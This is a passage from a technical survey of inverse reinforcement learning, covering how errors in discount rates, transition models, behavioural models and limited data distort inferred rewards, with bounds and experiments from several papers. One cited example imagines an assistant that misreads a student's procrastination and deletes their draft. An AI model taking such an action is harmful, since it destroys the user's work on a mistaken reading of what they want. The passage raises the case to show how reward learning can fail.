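Suppose the only reward is 100 for going through a certain door. A shortcut reaches the door in one step with probability 0.64 and otherwise ends in a dead end, while a longer path always reaches it in five steps. The longer path is better if γ⁴ is above 0.64, which is true at γ = 0.90 (γ⁴ ≈ 0.656) but not at γ = 0.89 (γ⁴ ≈ 0.627). A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with γ = 0.89 and β = 1 takes the shortcut 75% of the time. Suppose a learner knows that only going through the door can have a reward, but assumes γ = 0.90. Under that assumption, a positive reward would make the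 longer path better, so the learner infers from the demonstrator's preference for the shortcut that the reward is negative, about −77.

The STARC error is 1 even at the demonstrator's own discount rate and with no shaping terms. The restriction makes the result worse here because it excludes the logarithm of the policy, which would have been a harmless answer.

### Demonstrations from several environments

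Even with the right parameters and perfect data, a reward function learned in one environment is not guaranteed to transfer to another. Skalse and Abate proved that if the transition function changes anywhere, every observed policy fits pairs of reward functions that are arbitrarily close to exact opposites in the new environment. The same is true if the discount rate changes and actions affect the next state. Changing only the starting state does no harm, provided the agent could reach every state in the original environment.

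Observing the same agent in several environments helps, as Cao and colleagues showed, because terms that cancel in one environment may not cancel in another.

The transition probabilities still have to be right. Suppose the learner compares how often an agent gambles in two environments where the gamble leads to x with different probabilities. If it assumes these probabilities differ by 0.51 when they differ by 0.50, its estimate of how much more the agent values x than y is about 2% too low. If it assumes they differ by 0.02 when they differ by 0.01, its estimate is half the true figure.

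*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies which environments to choose when demonstrations are hard to obtain. A robotics laboratory, for instance, can easily change the weight of an object but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. The method first cycles through every available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the one that should reveal most about what is still uncertain. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, and that tasks have a fixed number of steps with no discounting, so errors in the discount rate do not arise.

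They proved that after the first phase, the worst loss across the available environments is roughly inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, however many environments there are. In an environment outside this set, aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal may cause a further loss, which more demonstrations cannot remove.

In one experiment, the learner had ten random environments with 20 states and five actions, and saw 100 demonstrations. The researchers measured its worst loss over 1,000 new environments. In one version the ten environments were about equally different, and in the other some were much more alike than others.

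| Source of demonstrations | Worst loss, equally different | Worst loss, unequally different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Each environment in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| One environment only | 0.182 | 0.244 |

Using several environments clearly helped in both versions, but choosing them carefully helped much more when some were nearly redundant. In a second experiment, with 100 mazes, active choice did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking each maze in turn did with 100. It often picked mazes where no goal could be reached. The expert moves at random in these mazes, which shows that it has no preference among the squares that aren't goals.

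If only one environment is available, a learner can still allow for errors in the transition function it assumes. Viano and colleagues proposed an algorithm for this in 2021, and Skalse and Abate cite it as an example of the more robust methods the field needs. No algorithm can distinguish two rewards that produce the same behaviour, but such a method may still reduce the error in the inferred reward in typical cases.

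### Discounting that is not exponential

People often seem to discount hyperbolically, so that a reward's value falls steeply over short delays and more slowly over long ones. Skalse and Abate mention work by Evans and colleagues (2016) on inferring rewards from agents that approximately do this, but they leave open whether the discount theorem has a hyperbolic counterpart.

The existing proof does not carry over directly to an agent that gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + t). For this agent, gaining 500 now and losing 1,000 at the next step cancel exactly, but the same trade starting one step later is worth 250 − 333 = −83. No single discount rate makes shaping terms cancel at every delay, so the theorem's assumption about shaping fails for this agent.

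A learner that assumes exponential discounting can misinterpret an agent that discounts hyperbolically. Suppose the agent divides each reward by one plus its delay in steps. It prefers 10 now to 15 at the next step, because it values the 15 at only 7.5. If both rewards are five steps further away, it values them at 1.67 and 2.14 and prefers the 15. Under exponential discounting, the first preference requires γ to be below ⅔ and the second requires γ to be above ⅔. Whichever rate the learner assumes, it must attribute at least one of these choices to a mistake or to a difference in the rewards themselves.

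The transition theorem applies unchanged to hyperbolic discounters. Redistribution does not change the expected reward at any step, so it does not affect an agent that cares about expected reward, however that agent discounts future rewards.

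## Estimating the policy from a limited number of demonstrations

Even if a demonstrator follows the assumed model exactly and the learner knows every parameter, the learner sees only a finite number of choices, so its estimate of the policy will almost always be slightly wrong. Under the noisy models, the inferred reward depends on the logarithms of the action probabilities, so we need to know how accurately the learner can estimate these logarithms from limited demonstrations.

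### Sampling error in a log-probability

Suppose the learner observes N visits to a state, and the demonstrator takes some action there with probability p, independently each time. The number of times the action appears has variance Np(1 − p), so the observed frequency has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). The slope of log p is 1/p, so taking the logarithm multiplies a small error by about 1/p:

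standard error of the log-probability ≈ √((1 − p)/(Np))

For a rare action, the relative standard error of the estimated probability is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of times the action appears. A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires about 100 appearances. If the demonstrator takes the action once in a thousand visits to a state, that means about 100,000 visits. After 500 visits, the probability that the action has never appeared is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61.

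In the three-action example, the inferred reward gap between the second and third actions has a standard error of 0.39 after 100 visits to the state. The true gap is 1, so the estimate of 1.6 from the counts 70, 25 and 5 was only about 1.5 standard errors too high. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 1,500 visits. If the state occurs once in 1,000 steps, as the alarm did, the learner needs a record of about 1.5 million steps.

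### Actions that never appear

If an action never appears in the demonstrations, its observed frequency is 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. The learner has to replace this with a finite number, and any replacement amounts to an assumption about the reward.

The simplest remedy is to add a small constant c to every action's count. With three actions, 500 visits and c = 1, an unseen action gets a probability of 1/503 and a log-probability of −6.2. With c = 0.01, the log-probability is −10.8. If α = 1, changing c from 1 to 0.01 therefore changes the inferred reward by 4.6. This method also gives all unseen actions in a state the same log-probability, as if the demonstrator were indifferent between a mildly inconvenient action and a catastrophic one.

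Raising small probabilities to a fixed minimum, as described earlier, can cause an error that more data will not correct. Regularisation, which penalises extreme or complicated policies, can have a similar effect. For example, a penalty that favours randomness makes the demonstrator's preferences look weaker than they are, and this distortion disappears only if the penalty shrinks as the data grow.

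A learner can also restrict the class of policies or rewards so that it can use evidence from similar situations. Suppose a driver has never turned the wrong way into a particular one-way street, and has passed thousands of others without doing so. If the reward has a single weight for driving the wrong way, the learner can estimate that weight from all the streets together, assuming the driver dislikes driving the wrong way equally on each of them.

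### How fast the error shrinks

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study a learner of this kind, whose reward is a weighted sum of d known features. They assume that the learner is given the environment and α, that the weights and features are bounded, and that any change in the weights would change the expert's behaviour. When the number of demonstrated trajectories, n, is large enough, the squared error in the weights, scaled by the curvature described earlier, falls in proportion to 1/n. The excess KL divergence, which is how much worse the learner fits the expert than the best policy in its class does, falls at the same rate. Earlier work had guaranteed only a rate of 1/√n for the excess error.

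If the environment is deterministic and the model is correct, the expected divergence is about d/(2n) for large n. With 10 features and 1,000 trajectories, that is about 0.005. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also proved that no method can improve on the 1/n rate for the weights in this case.

Even with the faster rate, learning about rare actions takes many demonstrations. Suppose each trajectory is a single choice, and one feature marks an action that the expert takes once in a thousand times. The curvature along that feature's weight is about 0.001/α. With α = 1, estimating the weight with a standard error of 0.1 again takes about 100,000 demonstrations.

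Random transitions add another source of error, because the method matches the average features of the demonstrations, which depend partly on chance. Maximum likelihood avoids this noise by considering only the expert's choices, but its optimisation problem is generally not convex. It is not known whether any method is both statistically optimal and computationally practical in this setting.

Belomestny and colleagues allow more flexible rewards, assuming only that the soft Q-function varies smoothly with the state. If the state has m dimensions and the Q-function has smoothness s (roughly, the number of times it can be differentiated), the squared reward error falls in proportion to

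N^(−2s/(2s + m))

apart from logarithmic factors. For s = 2, halving the error takes about 8 times as much data with two dimensions and 128 times as much with ten. They proved a lower bound with the same exponent, so no method can avoid this slowdown without stronger assumptions.

The data come from one long record, in which nearby steps are not independent. The bound therefore uses N/τ, where τ is the number of steps after which the state of the process depends little on where it started. If τ is 50, then 10,000 steps count as only 200. The analysis also assumes a limit on how much the actions' values differ within a state, which keeps every action's probability above some minimum.

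### Error that more data does not remove

If the expert's policy is outside the learner's policy class, the divergence between expert and learner under Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's method has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the other stays fixed at the divergence between the expert and the best policy in the class. The bound of Belomestny and colleagues has a similar fixed part, which also includes the effect of any regularisation penalty.

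A more flexible class reduces this part, but the inferred reward can still be wrong when the fit is good. Suppose the demonstrator in the three-action example has the bias described earlier, which shifts 0.02 of the probability from the second action to the third. The maximum-entropy model can fit the resulting policy perfectly, so as the data grow, the divergence approaches zero but the STARC error approaches 0.06.

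For an unbiased demonstrator, the typical STARC error from sampling is about 0.78/√N after N visits, which is 0.078 after 100 visits and 0.008 after 10,000. It falls below 0.06 after about 170 visits, and from then on the bias matters more than the sample size.

### Classification followed by regression

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* separates the estimation of the policy from the calculation of individual rewards. The user first fixes the average reward in each state under some reference policy μ. For example, μ might always do nothing, with a reward of zero. The method, called GenPQR, has three steps:

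1. Train a classifier to predict the agent's action from the state, and take the logarithm of each predicted probability.
2. Treat these logarithms, minus the fixed average, as rewards, and use repeated regressions to estimate the Q-function of μ.
3. Subtract from each action's Q-value the average Q-value under μ in that state, then add back the fixed average reward.

Apart from any estimation error, steps 2 and 3 only add potential shaping, so someone who just wants to compare policies in the same environment can stop after step 1. The regressions are needed to interpret individual rewards or apply them elsewhere.

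The error bound keeps the two kinds of estimation error separate:

reward error ≤ √C₁ · [Q-function error + (1 + γ√C₂/(1 − γ)) · log-policy error]

Each error is a root mean square over the observed states and actions. C₁ is the largest ratio of an action's probability under μ to its probability under the agent's policy, and C₂ also measures how well the data cover the states that matter for μ.

Suppose γ = 0.9, the agent does nothing 10% of the time in every state, and its actions don't affect which states it visits. If μ always does nothing, C₁ and C₂ are both 10, and the bound multiplies the log-policy error by 93. If μ is the agent's own policy, both constants are 1 and the multiplier is 10, but the user must know the agent's average reward in each state.

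With typical classifiers and regressions, both errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is now the number of observed transitions. The policy part is also multiplied by 1/√p, which is about 32 when p is 0.001. Here p is a lower limit on the true and estimated action probabilities. A further error remains if the regression class cannot represent the Q-functions it has to fit.

The table compares the mean squared reward errors of GenPQR and DeepPQR, averaged over 100 runs in a simulated environment with continuous states. DeepPQR is an earlier method that learns its value function only from transitions where the agent takes the reference action. Both methods used the same estimated policy.

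| Trajectories | Share of reference action | DeepPQR | GenPQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Five times as much data reduced GenPQR's error by only about a sixth, from 0.91 to 0.76. If the error came only from sampling, it would have fallen by about four fifths, so most of the remaining error probably comes from the approximations.

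With 2,500 trajectories, increasing the number of actions from 5 to 40 raised DeepPQR's error above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. In a test with 20 actions, the researchers added a second dataset that recorded outcomes but not actions, which let them estimate the average reward in each state. Adding 5,000 of these trajectories reduced GenPQR's error from 0.44 to 0.21.

### Returning every reward that fits

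Instead of choosing one reward, a learner can return the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that makes the expert's policy optimal. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli study this set for tasks with H steps and rewards between −1 and 1. A reward within these limits belongs to the set exactly when we can write it as

r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − E[V_{h+1}(S′)] − A_h(s, a) · 1{π_E(a|s) = 0}

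where h is the step, V_h is any function of the state with V_{H+1} = 0, and A_h(s, a) is any number that is at least zero. The V terms are potential shaping without discounting. The last term lets actions that the expert never takes be worse by any amount, while all the actions the expert does take must be equally good.

The set therefore depends on which actions the expert ever takes, not on how often it takes them. Suppose an expert considers the first and third actions equally good but takes the third only once in a thousand visits. If the learner hasn't seen the expert take the third action, its estimated set includes the reward (1, 0, −1). Every reward in the true set gives the first and third actions the same value, so the nearest one differs from (1, 0, −1) by 1 on at least one action.

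To rule out such errors, Metelli and colleagues assume a known minimum probability, π_min, for every action that the expert ever takes. The probability of missing such an action in N visits is at most (1 − π_min)ᴺ, so

N ≥ log(1/δ)/log(1/(1 − π_min))

visits keep it below δ. For π_min = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, that is about 3,000 visits, far fewer than the 100,000 needed to estimate the probability to within 10%, because the learner only has to see the action once. The researchers proved that the necessary number of samples grows without limit as π_min approaches zero, so without a minimum probability no fixed amount of data is enough.

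The learner also has to estimate the transition probabilities. If it can sample any action in any state, estimating the set to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ takes a number of samples of order

H³SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε²

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, H² replaces H³. Metelli and colleagues proved a lower bound of this order and showed that sampling every state and action equally often matches it up to logarithmic factors. The additional S in the brackets arises because the guarantee covers every reward in the set, including the one most sensitive to errors in the transition probabilities.

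Upper and lower bounds on the number of samples can grow at the same rate and still be far apart. For 10 states, 4 actions, 12 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.03, the lower bound is about 25,000 samples and the upper bound about 7 billion.

Simplifying the reward can make the set less stable. Suppose one action leads to state x with probability 0.51 and otherwise to state y, another leads to each with probability 0.5, and the expert chooses the first. If rewards depend only on the state, x must be at least as good as y. If sampling error changes the estimate of 0.51 to 0.49, the learner concludes that y is at least as good as x. More data eventually corrects this mistake, but the closer the true probability is to 0.5, the more data it takes.

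Most learners have a fixed dataset and can't choose where to sample. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, proved that such a learner generally cannot recover the feasible set if the data leave out some states and actions. Suppose nobody in the dataset takes a certain side road. Under one candidate reward, the expert's motorway route is worth 5, but the side road could be worth anything from 2 to 8 depending on where it leads, so the learner can't tell whether the expert is optimal under that reward.

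Their method therefore returns two sets of rewards. The smaller set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal wherever the unobserved actions lead, and the larger set contains those that make the expert optimal for at least one possibility of where they lead. The true set lies between these two. More demonstrations of the same kind make both estimates more accurate, but only data about the side road can close the gap between the sets. A more cautious version also allows for sampling error, so that the true set very probably lies between the two estimates.

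*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) describes another approach to offline data, which estimates a mapping from value and advantage functions to rewards. The feasible set consists of all the rewards this mapping can produce.

None of these methods removes the ambiguity of optimal behaviour. Metelli and colleagues leave open how a guarantee for the set of rewards relates to a guarantee for a single reward chosen from it.

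### Demonstrators who are not optimal

Demonstrations from less skilled people can narrow the feasible set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) adds such people to an optimal expert and finds that estimating the resulting set is statistically more demanding than with one expert. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do without the optimal expert. The user declares a limit ε_k on how far each demonstrator k falls short of the best policy, and the learner keeps every reward r for which

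max_d r·d − r·d_k ≤ ε_k for every k

Here d_k is the share of discounted time that demonstrator k spends taking each action in each state, and the maximum is over all such frequencies that a policy could produce. To fix the scale, the rewards must be non-negative and sum to 1.

Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set. Kim and colleagues measure the remaining error as the largest loss the truly optimal policy could have under any reward in the set. If some weighted average of the demonstrators' frequencies differs from the optimal frequencies by a total of x, this loss is at most x plus the same weighted average of their limits. A second guarantee requires every seriously wrong reward to be ruled out by at least one demonstrator's limit, but it doesn't require the demonstrators to be close to optimal.

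The method was tested on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that act as shortcuts. Each demonstrator provided 100 trajectories of 40 steps. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth demonstrator was optimal. In the other, each knew only one portal, a different one each time. The table shows the optimal policy's average loss under the inferred reward.

| Demonstrators | Method | Loss with 1 | Loss with 20 |
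|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the second version, twenty times as much data hardly helped the maximum-entropy learner, because most demonstrators ignored any given portal and the learner treated this as a preference.

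Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on demonstrations of arithmetic with five software tools. Each demonstrator could use only one tool correctly. The feasible-set method ranked the correct response above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for maximum entropy. A constant reward would score 50%.

The main weakness is that the user has to know the limits. If the limits are too loose, the set contains many wrong rewards, and if they are too tight, it excludes the true one.

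In Kim and colleagues' format, the three-action reward (1, 0, −1) becomes (⅔, ⅓, 0), and the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 falls short of the best policy by 0.14. If the user declares a limit of 0.15 on this shortfall and observes only 100 choices, sampling error has about a one-in-three chance of excluding the true reward. More choices from the same demonstrator make this less likely. But if the declared limit is 0.10, more data makes the exclusion more certain, and adding other demonstrators cannot restore the true reward.

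## When reward error grows in proportion to model error

A reward learner seldom searches every possible reward function. Usually someone has chosen a formula with a few adjustable numbers, such as the weights on travel time and cost, and the learner looks for the values that best explain the demonstrations. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan analysed this case and reached a more hopeful conclusion than Skalse and Abate. They found that, under certain assumptions, a more accurate model of the demonstrator guarantees a tighter limit on the reward error.

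The reward depends on a parameter vector θ, whose true value is θ*. A demonstrator with parameters θ takes action a in state s with probability g(a|s; θ), while the learner assumes that the probability is f(a|s; θ). With unlimited data, maximum likelihood picks the θ̂ that maximises

L(θ) = E[log f(a|s; θ)]

where the average is over the demonstrator's states and actions. The error in the reward is the Euclidean distance between θ̂ and θ*. KL divergence measures the error in the model:

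K = E[log g(a|s; θ*) − log f(a|s; θ*)]

K is zero when f predicts the demonstrator's behaviour exactly. Suppose two actions differ in value by θ, whose true value is θ* = 1, and the learner assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1. The model then predicts that the demonstrator takes the first action 73.1% of the time. If the demonstrator actually takes it 70% of the time, K is 0.0024 and the learner infers θ̂ = 0.85.

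### A small bias with a large effect

For a small bias to cause a large error, some θ′ far from θ* must predict almost the same behaviour as θ*. An adversary can then make the demonstrator, whose parameters are θ*, act exactly as the model predicts for θ′. The behaviour hardly changes, but θ′ now fits it perfectly. Skalse and Abate swap two policies in the same way to prove that robustness requires separation.

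A diner's choice between two dishes that differ only in salt shows how large the error can get. The dishes' values differ by kθ, where k is the difference in salt and θ is how much the diner likes salt.

1. The diner doesn't care about salt, so θ* = 0 and the model predicts that they order each dish half the time.
2. The saltier dish comes first on the menu, and this raises its share to 51%. K is only 0.0002.
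3. The learner attributes the imbalance to salt. It needs kθ̂ = log(0.51/0.49) = 0.04, so θ̂ = 0.04/k.
4. If k is 0.0004, θ̂ is 100. A smaller k makes the error as large as we like.

### How curvature limits the damage

Hong and colleagues assume strong log-concavity to rule out such cases. With one parameter, this means the second derivative of log f(a|s; θ) is at most −c for some positive constant c. With several, the function must curve downwards at least this fast in every direction. L is an average of such functions, so it does too.

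The bound on the reward error then takes three steps.

1. L is flat at its maximum θ̂ and curves downwards at a rate of at least c on the way to θ*. So L(θ̂) − L(θ*) is at least (c/2)‖θ̂ − θ*‖².
2. The same difference equals K minus the KL divergence between the demonstrator's behaviour and the fitted model's predictions.
3. KL divergence is never negative, so the difference is at most K.

Combining these gives

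‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ 2K/c

L is highest at θ̂, and an error in the model can leave the true parameters at most K below that maximum. If L falls steeply away from θ̂, the true parameters must therefore be close to θ̂, but if L is nearly flat, they could be far from it. In the salt example, c is k²/4, or 0.00000004, and the bound is 100, which is exactly the error that occurred.

The relationship is linear between K and the *squared* parameter error, so halving the parameter bound requires a K four times smaller. However, K itself grows roughly with the square of a small change in behaviour. With one state, K is at most D²/p, where D is the Euclidean distance between the true and predicted policies at θ* and p is the smallest predicted probability. The bound becomes

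‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ D√(2/(cp))

For fixed c and p, the parameter error therefore grows at most in proportion to the error in the action probabilities.

The proof requires curvature only in the learner's model between θ̂ and θ*. The demonstrator's real behaviour can depend on θ in any way. But the learner can't calculate K, because it depends on the unknown θ*. A good fit is no evidence that K is small. In the salt example, for instance, the fitted model matches the diner's orders perfectly.

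### Where the curvature vanishes

For a choice between two actions, the second derivative of log f is −p(1 − p), where p is now the probability of the first action. The curvature is greatest when p is one half and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. In each case in the table, a bias lowers p by 0.01.

| θ* | Predicted p | Curvature at θ* | Inferred θ̂ | Error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
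| 0 | 0.500 | 0.25 | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 1.91 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 3.55 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.0025 | 4.37 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 4.59 | 5.4 | 44 |

The bound is almost exact for weak preferences and very loose for strong ones. A bias in the other direction is worse. If a demonstrator with θ* = 10 never took the second action, K would be only 0.000045, but the likelihood would keep rising with θ, so no finite estimate would maximise it.

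No positive c works for every θ, so even this simple model is strongly log-concave only if we limit the size of θ. With a limit of 2, c is 0.105, and with a limit of 10 it is 0.000045. The maximum length that made the noisy models separating is a similar restriction.

A very noisy demonstrator, like the patient with the tremor, also flattens the likelihood. The curvature is β²p(1 − p), where β is the inverse temperature, so it is at most 0.000025 when β is 0.01.

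Strong preferences cause the same problem when people compare options directly. The Bradley-Terry model, which is standard for training language models on human preferences, is the two-action Boltzmann model with a score for each option. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) studies how the model's prediction for one pair of options depends on the other pairs. The score difference between options i and j is the difference between i and k plus the difference between k and j, so a learner can predict how people would compare i and j even if nobody has compared them.

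In the paper's example, people prefer i to k 99% of the time and k to j 2% of the time. Two trained models learn the 2% correctly, but one learns 98.01% for the first comparison and the other learns 99.99%. The first model predicts that people prefer i to j 50% of the time. The second predicts 99.5% by the formula, although the paper reports 96%.

Xu and Kankanhalli also calculated how common such sensitivity is. If the two known probabilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the prediction changes more than twice as fast as the first probability in about 7% of cases, and more than ten times as fast in about 0.3%. These cases are rare in a uniform sample, but they occur where preferences are strongest, and a developer may want a model to have very strong preferences against dangerous behaviour.

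They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on invented preferences between dogs, cats and birds. In every training set, the first animal was preferred to the second 99% of the time, while the share preferring the second to the third varied from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points. After training, they asked each model 200 times to choose between the first and third animals, which the data never compared. The share of answers choosing the first animal moved from near 0% to near 100% over comparatively small changes in the data. Some of these jumps occurred outside the regions where the theory predicts high sensitivity, so vanishing curvature is probably not the whole explanation.

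One remedy is to weaken the strongest preferences in the data, though this represents them less accurately. Another is to ask people to rank three or more options at a time. Xu and Kankanhalli proved that the corresponding model has a smaller region of high sensitivity, but rankings cost more to collect.

### Tasks with more than one step

In a single decision where the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the Boltzmann log-likelihood is concave in θ. It may not be concave in longer tasks, because Q* is the value of an action if the agent acts optimally afterwards, and the optimal later actions can change with θ.

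Suppose a café sells tea, worth θ to a customer, and coffee, worth −θ. Going home is worth 0. A customer with θ = 1 goes for the tea and one with θ = −1 goes for the coffee, so the model predicts that each visits the café 73% of the time. If the records show only that a customer visited, not what they bought, θ = 1 and θ = −1 fit equally well and θ = 0 fits worse. The likelihood has two peaks with a dip between them, so it is not log-concave.

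Recording a few orders would not help much. If one recorded decision in a thousand is an order, and a customer with θ* = 1 buys coffee 60% of the time because the queue for tea is long, the higher peak is near −1. The parameter error is then about 2, even though K is less than 0.001.

The maximum causal entropy model avoids this problem if transitions are deterministic and the learner has complete trajectories. The log-probability of a trajectory is then a concave function of the weights, but it can still be flat in some directions, so c is not necessarily positive.

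Hong and colleagues apply their analysis to short-sightedness and mistaken beliefs about how the environment works, two biases that matter in longer tasks. A guarantee is possible when a bias changes every Q-value by at most η. For a Boltzmann-rational model, K is then at most β²η²/2, so the parameter error is at most βη/√c.

If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the largest possible change in a Q-value when γ falls from 0.90 to 0.89 is 10 − 9.09 = 0.91. With β = 1 and c = 0.1, the parameter error is at most 2.9. The same calculation for a fall from 0.99 to 0.98 gives a change of 50 and a bound of 158. The guarantee may therefore be too weak to use when the agent looks far ahead.

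This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem that an arbitrarily small discount error can ruin the inference. Their proof adds large shaping terms to the reward. If the learner's formula includes adjustable shaping terms, changing them does not affect predicted behaviour, so c is zero and the bound no longer applies. If the formula leaves them out, the learner can't infer a reward that is wrong in this way.

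### Evidence from experiments

The adversarial bias and the linear bound don't settle which of these two cases real demonstrators resemble. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan therefore ran experiments in discrete and continuous control tasks, with both simulated and human data, and reported that the results supported their theory. Skalse and Abate cite *Human irrationality* for a similar pattern, in which wrong behavioural models caused large reward errors but less misspecified models caused smaller ones.

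Experiments like these can show that reward error tends to shrink as the behavioural model improves, at least for the biases tested. They can't rule out a harmful bias that nobody thought to include. An ordinary bias isn't chosen to follow the flattest direction of the likelihood, as an adversary's would be, but in the salt example, a preference for the first item on a menu and a feature that hardly varied were enough to distort the inferred reward.

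A linear bound is appealing in practice because gradual improvements in modelling people proportionally lower the limit on reward error. Those improvements require evidence beyond the demonstrations. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that a learner cannot reliably infer both the reward and the behavioural model from a single set of data by looking for the simplest combination.

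### Skalse and Abate's objections

Skalse and Abate make three criticisms of this analysis, and note that Hong and colleagues recognise these as limitations. The first is that Euclidean distance is a poor guide to how differently two rewards rank policies. For example, when θ* is 10 in the table above, the parameter error is 5.4 but the STARC error is 0, because the inferred reward still ranks the actions correctly.

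Bounding the parameters and setting a minimum for what is at stake lets us convert one measure into the other. Suppose that changing θ by one unit changes the reward function by at most Λ in Euclidean length, and that the true canonical reward has length at least m. Projection does not lengthen the difference between two rewards, so the earlier inequality for canonical rewards gives

STARC error ≤ (Λ/m)√(2K/c)

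For the rewards (1, 0, −1), with one weight per action, Λ is 1 and m can be 1.41. A bias that moves a probability of 0.02 from the second action to the third gives K = 0.0029, and the smallest relevant curvature is about 0.12. These values give a bound of 0.16 on the STARC error, and the actual error is 0.06.

The formula also shows why the theorem about continuous models doesn't conflict with the linear bound. That theorem allows rewards with almost nothing at stake, so m can be as close to zero as we like. Hong and colleagues don't need a minimum m, because they accept a learner reversing a very weak preference.

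The second criticism is that they assume that a single reward fits the data best, which is false in most applications. With one weight per action, for example, adding the same number to every weight leaves the predictions, and therefore the likelihood, unchanged. Requiring the weights to sum to zero restores uniqueness here, and loses nothing as long as the environment stays the same. Such a rule doesn't help in the café example, where the likelihood's two peaks represent different tastes.

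Skalse and Abate also object that strong log-concavity is "rather opaque" and that Hong and colleagues do not say whether to expect it in typical circumstances. For a single Boltzmann choice, the conditions are fairly clear: the parameters must be bounded, the features must differ enough between actions, and the weights must have no redundant direction. For longer tasks, whether strong log-concavity holds depends on the environment. A learner can calculate the curvature of the likelihood at θ̂, and a value near zero is a reason to distrust the estimate. A large value is less conclusive, since the likelihood may have another peak elsewhere.

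### Doing without curvature in every direction

Later work often accepts that the data say little about some parameters. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the behavioural model is correct and the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. The weights are bounded and sum to zero. With n comparisons, the error satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

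‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C√((d + log(1/δ))/n)

The subscript Σ means that an error in the weights is measured by how much it changes the score differences in the comparisons people made. Suppose that in 999 of 1,000 comparisons the two options differ by one unit in the first feature only, and in the remaining comparison they differ by one unit in the second feature only. An error of 1 in the first weight then counts as almost 1, but the same error in the second weight counts as 0.03. If the options never differ in the second feature, an error in its weight counts as 0.

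A small error by this measure does not guarantee good decisions. Zhu and colleagues proved that for any number of comparisons above one, there are problems in which choosing the action with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average. A rarely compared action may look best only because its estimated reward is far too high. Their remedy, pessimism, lowers the estimated reward of actions that the data cover poorly. If the data cover the good actions well enough, the loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

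When the model is wrong, giving up curvature can also slow the improvement. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers a learner that can't see the true state and estimates it with an imperfect model of the environment. The strong-convexity argument again bounds the error only in directions the data cover. To bound the error in other directions, the learner adds a penalty of strength ζ on large parameters, which creates artificial curvature but also biases the estimate.

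If ε is the average error in the learner's beliefs about the state, wrong beliefs contribute a term proportional to ε/√ζ to the bound on reward error, and the penalty contributes a term proportional to √ζ. A stronger penalty (a larger ζ) reduces the first term and increases the second. Their sum is smallest when ζ is proportional to ε, and both terms are then proportional to √ε. Halving the sum therefore requires reducing ε to a quarter of its value.

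## Biased and human demonstrators in experiments

The bounds so far take the policy error as given. Its size in practice depends on how people depart from the standard models, and many known departures are neither small nor random.

### Bias and noise

Unlike noise, such as sometimes pressing the wrong button, a systematic bias pushes choices the same way whenever a similar situation arises. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, mistakes that lose a lot of reward are rare, but a biased person may make the same one every time.

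*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Psychologists call this kind of underestimate the planning fallacy. If the student keeps missing deadlines this way, a learner that allows only for random noise in their behaviour will conclude that they don't much mind missing them. A learner that wrongly assumes the student overvalues short-term rewards may instead infer that they enjoy long nights of writing, and an assistant acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

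Biases can also change the policy a great deal. From some squares, the short-sighted planner described earlier goes the opposite way to a far-sighted one, so a guarantee for small perturbations doesn't apply. The reward error may still be small if the learner knows about the bias, because it then depends on whether different rewards lead to different behaviour.

### Simulated biases

Chan, Critch and Dragan carried out an early systematic study of these errors in *Human irrationality*. An optimal planner can find the value of each state by repeating this update until the values settle:

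V(s) ← max E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)]

The maximum is over actions a. The researchers produced a range of biases by changing one part of the update at a time:

| Part changed | Resulting bias |
|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Boltzmann noise |
| Transition probabilities | Illusion of control, optimism or pessimism |
| Rewards | Aversion to losses, insensitivity to large amounts |
| Sum of present and future reward | Caring mainly about the best moment |
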